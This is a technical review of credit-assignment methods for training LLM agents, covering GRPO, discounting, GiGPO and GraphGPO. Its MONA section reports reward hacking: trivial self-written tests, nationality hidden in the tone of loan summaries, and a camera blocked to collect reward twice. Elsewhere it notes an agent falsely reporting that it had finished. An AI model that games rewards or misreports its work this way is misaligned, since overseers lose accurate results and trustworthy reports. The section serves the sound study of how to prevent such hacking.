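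Deng and colleagues measured this effect in mathematics, using small models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question they reset the model, applied one GRPO update, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answers changed. The update should have made the right answers more likely, but for many questions it barely did, and for some it made them less likely. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement.

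To test the role of the penalties, the update was repeated with all negative scores set to zero. The right answers then gained much more probability on many questions, sometimes several times as much. The questions where right answers had gained least in the original update tended to have wrong answers that were almost right. One such question was how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly and sets up the right comparison, but leaves 29 off the list of odd numbers and so counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes as much as the omission.

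Before choosing each token, the model converts all the text so far into a list of numbers, its internal representation. A penalty on a token in a wrong answer carries over to a token in a right answer when both the representations and the model's prediction errors are similar at those two points. This often happens when the answers share several correct steps. Deng and colleagues used these similarities to score each question and predict which right answers would gain least. Depending on the model, five or six of the ten highest-scoring questions were among the ten with the smallest gains, compared with about two for a random ranking.

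Their remedy, NTHR, uses the same calculation on single tokens. It finds the tokens in wrong answers whose penalties would do most damage to right answers, and reduces those penalties. Many of these tokens turn out to belong to correct steps. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the MATH dataset:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
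| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Ins | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

All four models improved slightly, but the tests were small. The AIME24 benchmark has only 30 problems, so a single extra solution adds almost 0.7 points to the average across benchmarks. That accounts for most of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain.

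Removing the penalties altogether was worse than keeping them. The same Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% when it learned only from right answers, 1.3 points below ordinary GRPO. Failed attempts evidently contain useful information about what to avoid, but that information is hard to separate from the correct work around it.

### Collapse in search agents

In a follow-up study, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found a more serious version of the problem in agents. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each attempt consisted of one or more searches followed by an answer, and the reward depended on the answer. All four models collapsed within 300 training steps under ordinary GRPO, with rewards falling to zero.

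In one run, the probability of correct responses began to fall long before the rewards did. It was flat at first, then declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120, and rewards rose throughout both periods. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients grew, and training broke down. When Deng and colleagues applied single updates to a sample of questions at steps 120 to 140, correct responses became less likely on more than half of those questions.

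In the same study, a first search counted as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a search in a correct attempt. Among attempts that ended with a wrong answer, the share with a correct first search rose during training to about 60% at step 140. Over the same period, the probability of the first search fell faster than that of the next action. This fits the example of the failed repair, in which sound early steps share the penalty for a later mistake.

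Deng and colleagues describe the collapse as self-reinforcing. Penalties reduce the model's confidence in both correct and incorrect responses. An improbable wrong response produces a larger prediction error, so its penalty has more influence on the correct responses that resemble it. Those correct responses become even less probable, and the next penalties do more damage. Search results add to the problem by putting text into the context that the model would not have written itself, which makes its later actions less probable.

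The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a term to the training objective that penalizes drops in probability. It applies to successful attempts and to attempts with a score of zero, but only when an action as a whole has become less likely. With enough weight on this term, none of the four models collapsed. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% with GRPO to 48.0% with LLDS for the 7-billion-parameter base model, and from 39.6% to 48.3% for its instruction-tuned version. The GRPO figures come from the best point before collapse.

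It is less certain that penalties on good searches caused the collapse. Other researchers have blamed differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them, or the extreme weights that improbable wrong responses can receive. Deng and colleagues object that neither explains why PPO is more stable in similar settings. But PPO's critic changes the training signal in several ways at once, and a term that resists falls in probability could prevent a collapse regardless of its cause. LLDS also protects successful attempts from the side effects of penalising good searches in failed ones, but does nothing directly for those searches.

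### Attempts that begin the same way

Uniform credit is less crude than it seems from a single failed attempt, because the same action can also earn credit in successful attempts. Suppose five of the eight coding attempts open the right file with exactly the same response, and two of those five succeed. The remaining three of the eight open different files and fail. The shared first step receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 three times, an average of about +0.35. The update therefore makes opening the right file more likely, although most attempts that began with it failed.

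Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this holds in general. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an attempt. When several attempts in a group share the same beginning, GRPO's update is the same as if that beginning had its own reward, equal to the average final reward of the attempts that share it. So a routine first step shared by all eight attempts receives a total of zero, because the rewards and penalties cancel. The proof assumes one update per batch and a common version of the objective in which every token has equal weight.

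How much this helps depends on how often attempts overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with six attempts per problem. In 99.8% of the groups, at least two attempts began identically, though a single shared token was enough to count. Longer overlaps became more common as training went on and the model's answers grew more uniform.

Agents probably benefit less, because attempts must match token for token from the beginning and an agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. If two attempts run the same command after differently worded reasoning, GRPO treats them as separate from the first different word onwards. A step that reaches the same state by another route doesn't count as shared either.

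Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in this hidden step reward. A beginning shared by five attempts enters the update five times, so GRPO pushes the probability of common beginnings up or down more strongly than that of rare ones. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. In tests with two small models and two training settings, it beat GRPO on 15 of 20 mathematics results and reached its best validation accuracy in less than half the steps on average. However, its updates are no longer guaranteed to be right on average, because that guarantee depends on counting common choices more often.

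A toy experiment shows why giving that up might sometimes help. A small model chose left or right four times, and one of the 16 possible paths earned the top reward of 1.0. In one version, the seven other paths with the same first move earned −1.0 and the remaining eight earned 0.7. Models trained with GRPO found the best path early but later stopped taking it, and they never took it in the last 50 training steps. Models trained with λ-GRPO took it about 75% of the time.

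Uniform credit does not cause GRPO's failure here, since an exact estimate of the advantage would also have discouraged the first move towards the best path. If the model chooses left and right equally often, that move leads to an average reward of −0.75, against 0.7 for the alternative, so its advantage is negative.

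## What discounting changes and what it cannot

The calculations so far have left the discount factor, γ, at 1. A lower value shrinks distant rewards, so the steps of one attempt can receive different signals even if the only reward comes at the end. The discounted return from step t is

Rₜ = Σ γ^(k−t) r_k = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−t) r_T

where the sum runs from k = t to the last step, T. Because it starts at t, a step gets no credit for rewards that the agent earned before it.

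### One failed repair, scored three ways

The table applies γ = 0.9 to the failed software repair under three scoring rules. The advantages from the earlier example are the values an exact method would give.

| Step | Advantage | Failure scores 0 | Failure scores −1 | Failure scores 0, step 2 earns +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the right file | +0.20 | 0 | −0.66 | 0.27 |
| 2. Reproduces the bug | +0.20 | 0 | −0.73 | 0.30 |
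| 3. Edits the wrong function | −0.60 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4. Runs an irrelevant test | −0.05 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 5. Submits the fix | −0.05 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |

If failure scores 0, every step of a failed attempt has a return of 0, whatever the discount factor. The agent may still learn from the attempt, because most algorithms subtract a baseline from the return. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares each step's return with the average over all steps in the batch. If eight attempts take five steps each and two succeed, that average is about 0.20 at γ = 0.9, so every step of every failure falls 0.20 below it. Opening the right file gets the same penalty as editing the wrong function, as it does under GRPO.

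If failure scores −1, discounting puts less blame on the early steps. But it also puts less blame on the wrong edit than on the irrelevant test after it, although the edit did twelve times as much damage. Suppose all eight attempts fail in this way. Subtracting the average return leaves +0.16, +0.09, +0.01, −0.08 and −0.18 for the five steps. Plain GRPO would get no training signal from such a group, while discounting produces one that depends only on each step's position. This signal reinforces the two good steps because they came early, and gives almost no weight to the edit that ruined the repair.

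Without discounting, the choice between 0 and −1 would make no difference to GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes any constant added to all the scores. With discounting, a constant added to the final score is multiplied by γ^(T−t) at each step, so it no longer cancels between attempts of different lengths.

Giving the agent a reward of 0.3 for reproducing the bug changes the result much more. Steps 1 and 2 now have positive returns, so training on the failed attempt reinforces them. Discounting contributes little to this, because with γ = 1 the returns would be 0.30, 0.30, 0, 0 and 0. The first two steps have higher returns than the rest because of the extra reward and because each return counts only rewards from the current step onward.

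Even then, step 1 gets 0.27 only because it comes before a rewarded step, so an irrelevant search in the same place would get the same. The sign of the final signal also depends on the other attempts. If half of the eight attempts earned the 0.3, the batch average would be about 0.26, and the returns for both good steps would be above it. If all eight did, the average would be about 0.32, and both returns would be slightly below it. Choosing step rewards that don't mislead the agent is a separate problem.

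### How far back a reward reaches

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A reward at the horizon counts for a little over a third of its value, and later rewards still count, but for less. The next table shows how much of a final reward reaches the first step of an attempt.

| Length of attempt | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
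|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 20 steps | 14% | 38% | 83% |
| 50 steps | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 steps | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

With γ = 0.95, the first of 50 steps receives 8% of the reward even if it decides the task, while a routine final step that submits the answer receives all of it.

A shared baseline can turn the credit for early steps negative, even in successful attempts. Suppose half the attempts in a batch succeed and all of them take 50 steps. At γ = 0.95 the average return is about 0.18, and the returns for roughly the first third of the steps in each successful attempt are below that. The same steps in failed attempts have a return of zero, which is further below average, so the signal still points in the right direction, but only when averaged over many attempts.

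### Mistakes that surface late

Discounting would do little harm if decisive mistakes usually happened just before the end. Evidence on this comes from *CUA-Recovery*, in which Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on long desktop computer tasks across several applications and annotated 619 failures. For each failure, they marked the root cause and the first step at which the error became explicit. They defined the root cause as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task was still solvable.

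The median distance between the root cause and the point where the error surfaced was 17 steps, and 78.1% of the errors surfaced at least three steps after the root cause. Among the 602 failures in which the error surfaced during the attempt, 60% showed the first clear evidence only at the final step. The final score comes no earlier than the visible error, so in a typical failure the root cause lies at least 17 steps before the score. With a reward of −1 for failure and a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the penalty at such a root cause is at most 42% of the penalty at the last step. At γ = 0.9, it is at most 17%.

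In one of these failures, a user asked for his usual restaurant order. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and kept building on that mistake. The error became clear only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. At γ = 0.95, step 3 would receive about 13% of the penalty on step 43.

Another agent was supposed to extract text from documents, but its command never reached the terminal. The agent mistook the idle terminal for a busy one and waited 96 times in a row until it ran out of actions. All the waits were equally pointless, yet discounting would give the first less than 1% of the penalty given to the last.

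The distances partly result from how Hu and colleagues built the tasks. They joined shorter tasks so that later steps depended on values found earlier, which lets an early mistake affect later steps. In two older collections of computer-use data, errors usually showed up at once, but those attempts were shorter, and the errors were either made by human demonstrators or injected deliberately. Some failures in the new data also fit discounting well. About 11% had premature completion as their root cause, meaning that the agent stopped or reported success with work still to do, so the mistake probably came at or near the end.

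For most of the other failures, how close an action came to the failure is a poor guide to whether it was the cause. The failed command-line attempts described earlier had a similar delay between the decisive error and the first visible problem.

### Shorter successes

Discounting also favours shorter successful attempts. Suppose two attempts start with the same action, and one succeeds after 10 steps and the other after 20. At γ = 0.95, that first action receives a return of 0.63 in the short attempt and 0.38 in the long one. If every attempt in the group succeeds, GRPO provides no signal, whereas discounting pushes the agent towards the shorter ones.

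In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this a length tax and measure its effect in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. A task might be to move a wake-up alarm and disable the others, and a program checks the final state. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model with step rewards for newly passed checks, both with and without discounting, and did the same with Feng and colleagues' method, which compares actions taken from matching states. The figures are the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

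| Model size | Ma and colleagues, γ = 0.95 | Ma and colleagues, γ = 1 | Feng and colleagues, γ = 0.95 | Feng and colleagues, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

Undiscounted training scored higher in all six comparisons. One gap was negligible, and scores for the same setting varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to about 7 points. Still, the differences for the two larger models are substantial. With discounting, the largest model scored lower than it did under ordinary GRPO (75.0%), even though it also received step rewards.

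Agents trained with discounting learned to stop sooner. Their attempts were 9% shorter than with GRPO for the smallest model and 20% shorter for the middle one, while undiscounted training left the length about the same. The lost successes were mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps. These results cover only one discount factor, and γ = 0.99 would penalize attempts like these much less.

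In some tasks the developer wants the agent to prefer short attempts. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a number from 1 to 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the hidden number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. With lower discount factors, the agent made fewer guesses and came close to the 5.6 turns (log₂ 50) that Liu and colleagues calculate for binary search. Without discounting, an agent that guessed 1, 2, 3 and so on would receive the same reward as one that searched efficiently, provided it found the number within the turn limit.

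The two experiments don't contradict each other. An extra guess in this game almost always indicates poor play, but an extra step in AppWorld may be needed to check a message before changing an alarm. Discounting reduces the reward by the same percentage for every step, whether or not the step is useful.

A developer can also apply the discount to successes alone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that searches the web and averages 23 reasoning steps per task. For a correct attempt, step i receives r × γ^(T−i), where r is the outcome reward. The stated purpose is efficiency, because when two attempts are both correct, the early actions of the shorter one earn more. Failed attempts keep an undiscounted score, so the method doesn't separate their good steps from their mistakes.

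### Slower failures

Leaving failures undiscounted also prevents an agent that has no chance of succeeding from improving its return by wasting time. If a failure after T steps scores −1 and that score is discounted, the return from the first step is −γ^(T−1), which moves towards zero as the attempt gets longer. At γ = 0.95, this return is −0.63 for an agent that fails after 10 steps and −0.08 for one that fails after 50.

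An agent can have this incentive to delay even when it has some chance of success. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of being right if it submits now. Its expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, taking ten pointless steps before submitting raises that to −0.4 × 0.95¹⁰, or about −0.24. Delay raises the discounted score whenever the expected final score is negative and lowers it whenever the expected final score is positive.

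When success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the expected score can't be negative, so the agent never has a reason to stall. However, every step of a failed attempt then has a return of zero. For discounting to separate the steps of a failure, the developer has to give the failure a negative score, but then the agent benefits from delaying it. A limit on the number of steps caps this benefit, and a small penalty per step can outweigh it, though the penalty adds further pressure towards short attempts.

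### Counting steps or tokens

All these examples multiply the reward by γ once per step, but a programmer could instead apply it once per token. Suppose the software agent writes five responses of 200 tokens each, and γ = 0.99. The first response keeps 96% of the final reward when discounting is by step, but its first token keeps only about 0.004% (roughly 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) when discounting is by token.

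Discounting by token would also penalize reasoning, because the discount would depend mostly on how much the agent wrote. If an agent wrote 500 tokens before a command instead of 100, the credit for everything before that response would shrink by a factor of more than 50, even if the extra reasoning led to a better command.

The problem arises because token-level training usually places the reward at the end. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, only the last token the agent generates in the whole attempt receives the reward. Liu and colleagues observe that successful token-level work tends to combine a single outcome reward with γ = 1.

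*Turn-PPO* (2025) applies the discount once per response instead of once per token. The critic predicts a value Vₙ for the nth response, and the advantage of an intermediate response is γVₙ₊₁ − Vₙ. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a long response is discounted no more than a short one. The amount of computation stays the same because only the calculation of the training loss changes.

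Other methods use both scales. *VAGEN* (2025) first calculates an advantage for each response and adds it to that response's last token. It then works backwards through the tokens, multiplying the signal at each one by a token-level discount factor and by λ, which controls how much the estimate relies on later predictions. If the product of these two numbers were 0.99, the first token of a 500-token response would receive less than 1% of the response's advantage, so the product has to be very close to 1.

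*VETTA* (2026) avoids this by giving the whole response its advantage directly. A separate token-level calculation then shifts credit between tokens, with adjustments that average zero within each response. This calculation skips the environment's replies, so a long web page doesn't push earlier steps further from the reward.

Many agent papers, including the one by Xu and colleagues, set γ to 1, which means they don't discount rewards. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models do the same. In general reinforcement learning, a task may continue forever, and discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite. An agent's attempt has a limited number of steps, so the sum is finite without discounting.

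GRPO in its usual form also can't apply a discount, because it treats the whole attempt as a single action with a single score, which fixes γ at 1. Liu and colleagues note that developers using GRPO often adjust the maximum number of steps instead to make the agent more efficient.

Sometimes γ = 1 matches what the developer wants to measure. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide which of several other models should work on a problem at each turn. The training aims to limit the share of calls that go to any one model, and a call counts the same toward that share whether it comes early or late. The paper defines the return with a discount factor, but its result that turns the limit into a simple penalty per call assumes γ = 1.

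### A flawed draft that leads to a good one

Discounting is more useful when each step produces something a program can score. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia graphics chips. At each step the model writes a complete kernel, a program tests and times it, and the model uses the results to write the next version. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, so a kernel that runs twice as fast scores 2.3.

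Baronio and colleagues first trained the model on single attempts, and its reward stopped rising after 50 training steps. Many kernels were one syntax error away from working but scored 0, which discouraged the model from producing them. When they moved to several rounds of revision, they considered two simple ways to assign credit. One was to give each kernel only its own score, but early drafts would then get no credit for leading to good kernels later. They also considered giving every kernel the best score from any round, which would have rewarded good and bad kernels equally. They settled on the discounted sum of a kernel's own score and all later ones.

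Suppose the first kernel is incorrect, the second is correct at half the standard speed, and the third runs 1.5 times as fast as the standard. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8. The returns are:

| Kernel | Own score | Return at γ = 0.4 | Return at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incorrect | 0 | 0.61 | 1.79 |
| 2. Correct but slow | 0.8 | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| 3. Correct and fast | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The incorrect first draft receives credit at either setting. At γ = 0.8, it earns almost as much as the best kernel, and the slow kernel earns more than the best one, because each early kernel's reward includes the discounted scores of all later kernels. At γ = 0.4, better kernels earn more. This may partly explain why γ = 0.4 worked best in tests with eight rounds of revision. With fewer rounds and γ = 0.8, using the highest discounted score worked better than using the sum.

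An effective horizon of less than two steps suits kernel writing because each version revises the last, so a version's main effect appears in the next score. The same horizon would be useless for the restaurant order, which went wrong 40 steps before anyone could tell.

The final model, Kevin, learned from four rounds per attempt. Baronio and colleagues then tested it on 100 new tasks, with 16 attempts of eight rounds each:

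| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Average best speed relative to the standard | Average speed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10 | 0.40 |

Training over several rounds made the best kernels faster but did not increase the number of tasks solved. The two models also differed in more than how credit was assigned, because only Kevin practised revising its own work. When both models wrote 128 independent kernels per task without revision, the one trained on single attempts had a slight lead in speed (0.70 against 0.65). The comparison is therefore better evidence for training on revision as a whole than for discounted credit in particular.

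A flawed draft gets credit only if a later draft works. If no kernel in an attempt works, all the scores are 0, so all the returns are too, as in the failed software repair.

### Crediting each step without its consequences

At γ = 0, a step receives credit only for its own immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MONA* as a safety measure against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. A multi-step hack needs one step to set up the opportunity and another to exploit it. The setup is reinforced only if it receives credit for the later reward, through the same mechanism that credits a useful early draft.

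Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) optimises one step at a time. Because this leaves out information about the future, an overseer scores how useful each action seems for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a fixed rule, but the score must not depend on what the action led to.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

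- **Writing tests, then code.** A model first wrote test cases, which another model checked for correctness, and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests that a poor program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.
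- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The artificial data made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
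- **A camera and two boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could collect the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in a single box as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested optimisation horizons between one step and the whole task in the grid world. Hacking became more likely as the horizon lengthened. When they added noise to the overseer's scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but some intermediate horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

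The tests of MONA with language models had only two steps. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits in a single step, such as writing a program that returns the expected answer to each test. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, where they consider closer monitoring a better first response.

In the failed software repair, this approach would separate the steps in a way that discounting cannot. An overseer would probably approve of opening the right file and reproducing the bug, and the later failure would not reduce that credit. The wrong edit is harder to judge, because an overseer who doesn't know where the bug is may approve of it too.

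Running the agent many times from the edit onwards would reveal the mistake, since few runs would succeed. But MONA rules out this kind of evidence. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with the results of a frozen model finishing the job, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. An estimate based on real outcomes is more likely to reveal a mistake that looks reasonable, but it also gives credit to any hidden trick that works.

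## Comparing actions taken from the same state

Running an agent many times from one state gives a good estimate of how an action affects the outcome, but doing this at every step of every attempt would take far too much compute. A group of eight attempts at one task already contains some of the same information, because separate attempts often pass through the same state and then take different actions. Comparing their results shows which action worked out better. Feng and colleagues used this comparison in a training method called Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which keeps GRPO's score for the whole attempt and adds a score for each step.

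### From matching states to a score

GiGPO works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at one task, all from the same starting state.
2. Each attempt receives GRPO's score, its reward minus the group's average. This is the trajectory advantage.
3. A program collects all steps that start from an identical state. They can come from different attempts or from repeated visits within one attempt.
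4. For each step, the program calculates the discounted return, with γ = 0.95.
5. It subtracts the average return of all steps in the same state group. The result is the step advantage.
6. It adds the two advantages together, with equal weight.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional at both levels. If a state occurs only once, there is no other action to compare with the one taken there, so its step advantage is 0. If no state recurs, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

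The average return in a state group estimates V(s), which PPO would get from a critic. Each step's own return is a one-sample estimate of Q(s, a). Subtracting the group average from a step's return therefore estimates the advantage, but the estimate is noisy because it uses the result of a single attempt instead of the action's average result.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with two WebShop attempts that reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent opens the wrong item, returns to the results, opens the right item and succeeds. In the second, it goes to the next page and never finds the product. Across the two attempts, the agent takes three actions from the results page. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and the agent buys the right item immediately after opening it. Opening the right item is then one step away from the reward, and opening the wrong item is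 three steps away (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). The table treats these two attempts as the whole group and omits the division by the standard deviation.

| Action on the results page | Return | Step advantage | Trajectory advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Open the wrong item | 0.857 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

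The ranking is sensible, but GiGPO still reinforces choosing the wrong item almost as strongly as choosing the right one. Their scores differ only because of discounting. With γ = 1, both choices would have a return of 1.

More data would correct this slowly. If further attempts open the right item straight away and succeed, the average rises, but the wrong item's step advantage turns negative only once the group contains ten clicks on the right item alongside the one failure. Without the failure, a single click on the right item would be enough. The sign of the wrong item's step advantage therefore depends mostly on whether a failed attempt happened to visit the same page.

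### Why a failed step can't beat the average

With rewards of 1 and 0, every step of a failed attempt has a return of 0. No return can be lower, so the average return in each step's state group is at least 0, and the step advantage is at most 0. The trajectory advantage of a failed attempt can't be positive either. A failed attempt therefore never makes any of its actions more likely, however good they were.

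GiGPO does penalize the steps of a failed attempt differently. Suppose two of eight coding attempts succeed, in five steps each. All eight begin in the same state, where the average return is 2 × 0.95⁴ / 8 ≈ 0.20, so the failed repair's first step, opening the right file, has a step advantage of −0.20. Suppose also that only this attempt and the two successes reach the state just before the edit. The average return there is 2 × 0.95² / 3 ≈ 0.60, so the wrong edit has a step advantage of −0.60. Adding the trajectory advantage of −0.25 gives totals of −0.45 for opening the right file and −0.85 for the wrong edit. The wrong edit gets the larger penalty, as it should, but opening the right file is penalized more than it would be under GRPO.

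This can still come out right on average, for the same reason as uniform credit, but the failure itself adds no positive evidence.

*BiPACE* (2026) addresses part of this problem by averaging over steps that took the same action from the same state. It points out that this average would estimate Q(s, a), while GiGPO's group average estimates V(s). Suppose four attempts take action X from a state and three succeed, while four others take action Y and one succeeds. Ignoring discounting, GiGPO gives the one failed X a step advantage of −0.50. Averaging by action gives every X +0.25, including the one in the failed attempt.

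Feng and colleagues' penalty for invalid commands creates an exception because it lets returns fall below zero. A failed step can then have a return above its group's average, but only because fewer invalid commands followed it. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference. If a state group contains two failed steps and only one is followed by an invalid command, their scores are +1 and −1, the same as for a success and a failure.

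### Scoring an action by where it leads

Cheng and colleagues removed this limit with GraphGPO, a method that ignores how an attempt ended and measures how close each action brought the agent to success. It uses the merged graph of all attempts described earlier, in which d(s) is the length of the shortest recorded route from state s to success.

An action that leads from s to s′ receives the score

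R(s, a, s′) = r × ω^(d(s′) + c)

where r is the reward for success, c is the cost of the action (1 in the experiments), and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the score with distance. A state with no recorded route to success would have an infinite distance and give a score of 0. Cheng and colleagues worried that such a harsh penalty would discourage exploration, so they use the largest finite distance in the graph plus one.

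GraphGPO then compares each action's score with the scores of all actions that leave the same state, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. An action with no alternatives in the graph gets 0, so GraphGPO also adds GRPO's trajectory advantage to give every step some signal.

Cheng and colleagues' example with two attempts, mentioned earlier, is easier to follow as a walk through a house. An agent in the hallway holds a mug that belongs on the kitchen counter:

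- **Successful attempt:** hallway, living room, kitchen, pantry, kitchen again, then the agent puts the mug down.
- **Failed attempt:** hallway, kitchen, cellar, where the agent runs out of steps.

The kitchen is one step from success, and the hallway, living room and pantry are each two steps from it. Neither attempt found a way back from the cellar, so its distance is set to 2 + 1 = 3. With r = 1 and ω = 0.9, going from the hallway to the kitchen scores 0.9² = 0.81, and going from the hallway to the living room scores 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

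| State | Action | Attempt | Score | Graph advantage | Trajectory advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Go to the kitchen | Failed | 0.81 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Hallway | Go to the living room | Successful | 0.73 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Kitchen | Put the mug down | Successful | 0.90 | +1.35 | +1.00 | +2.35 |
| Kitchen | Go to the pantry | Successful | 0.73 | −0.32 | +1.00 | +0.68 |
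| Kitchen | Go to the cellar | Failed | 0.66 | −1.03 | −1.00 | −2.03 |

The graph advantages rank the moves as desired. The failed attempt's first move scores higher than the successful attempt's detour, and its fatal move has the lowest score in the kitchen group. GiGPO could not have ranked that first move above the detour, because every return in the failed attempt is 0.

When the two advantages are added, the trajectory advantage cancels the credit for the good first move, and the pointless trip to the pantry still gains probability. How much credit remains for a good step in a failed trajectory depends on how many trajectories in the group succeed. In a group of eight with two successes, a failure's trajectory advantage is −0.58, so a good step with a graph advantage of +1 has a total advantage of +0.42. With seven successes in eight, the failure's trajectory advantage is −2.65, so the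 same step loses probability. Cheng and colleagues kept the trajectory advantage because success rates fell by 1 to 4 percentage points without it.

The scores also depend on ω. Cheng and colleagues used 0.1 in ALFWorld, 0.2 in WebShop and 0.8 in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. At ω = 0.1, the three kitchen actions score 0.1, 0.001 and 0.0001, and their graph advantages are +1.41, −0.70 and −0.72, so the method hardly distinguishes a harmless detour from the fatal move. This seems to do little harm in practice, since success in ALFWorld varied only between 90.4% and 93.0% as ω went from 0.1 to 0.8.

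### What the two propositions establish

Cheng and colleagues prove two properties of GraphGPO for deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

Of two actions taken from the same state, the one with the shorter remaining route gets the higher graph advantage, because the score falls as distance grows and both actions share the same average and standard deviation. The ranking therefore always follows the recorded distances, but those distances may be wrong. For example, the cellar counts as a dead end only because neither attempt walked back up the stairs.

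The second concerns noise in the feedback. Under GRPO or GiGPO, the same step receives different feedback depending on how each attempt ends. In GraphGPO, once the graph is fixed, a given step always receives the same score, so the variance of its feedback is zero. But the proof leaves out the variation in the graph itself, which is built from a random sample of attempts. Another eight attempts might find a shortcut and change the distances. The argument that a deterministic environment makes the graph deterministic doesn't hold, because the agent still chooses its actions at random.

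Distance also doesn't account for how hard a route is to follow. If one attempt in eight reached the goal from some state by luck, GraphGPO treats that state as close to success, whereas the average return would reflect that the agent usually fails from there. Because GraphGPO measures what is possible, it can recognise good steps in failed trajectories, but it can also reward steps towards states from which the current agent seldom succeeds.

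### How often states recur, and what the comparison costs

Feng and colleagues tracked the size of the state groups while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. Throughout training, more than 65% of states recurred. Early on, over a fifth of the groups had ten or more members, even though there were only eight attempts, because the agent kept repeating ineffective actions and walking in circles. By iteration 140, most groups had six to eight members, which suggests that nearly all the attempts were following the same path.

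A recurring state helps only if the returns differ. If a failed attempt visits one cupboard twelve times and no other attempt goes there, the state has a group of twelve, but every return is 0. Late in training, all eight attempts can also take the same action in a state, leaving no alternatives to compare. The share of recurring states therefore overstates the share of steps that get a useful signal.

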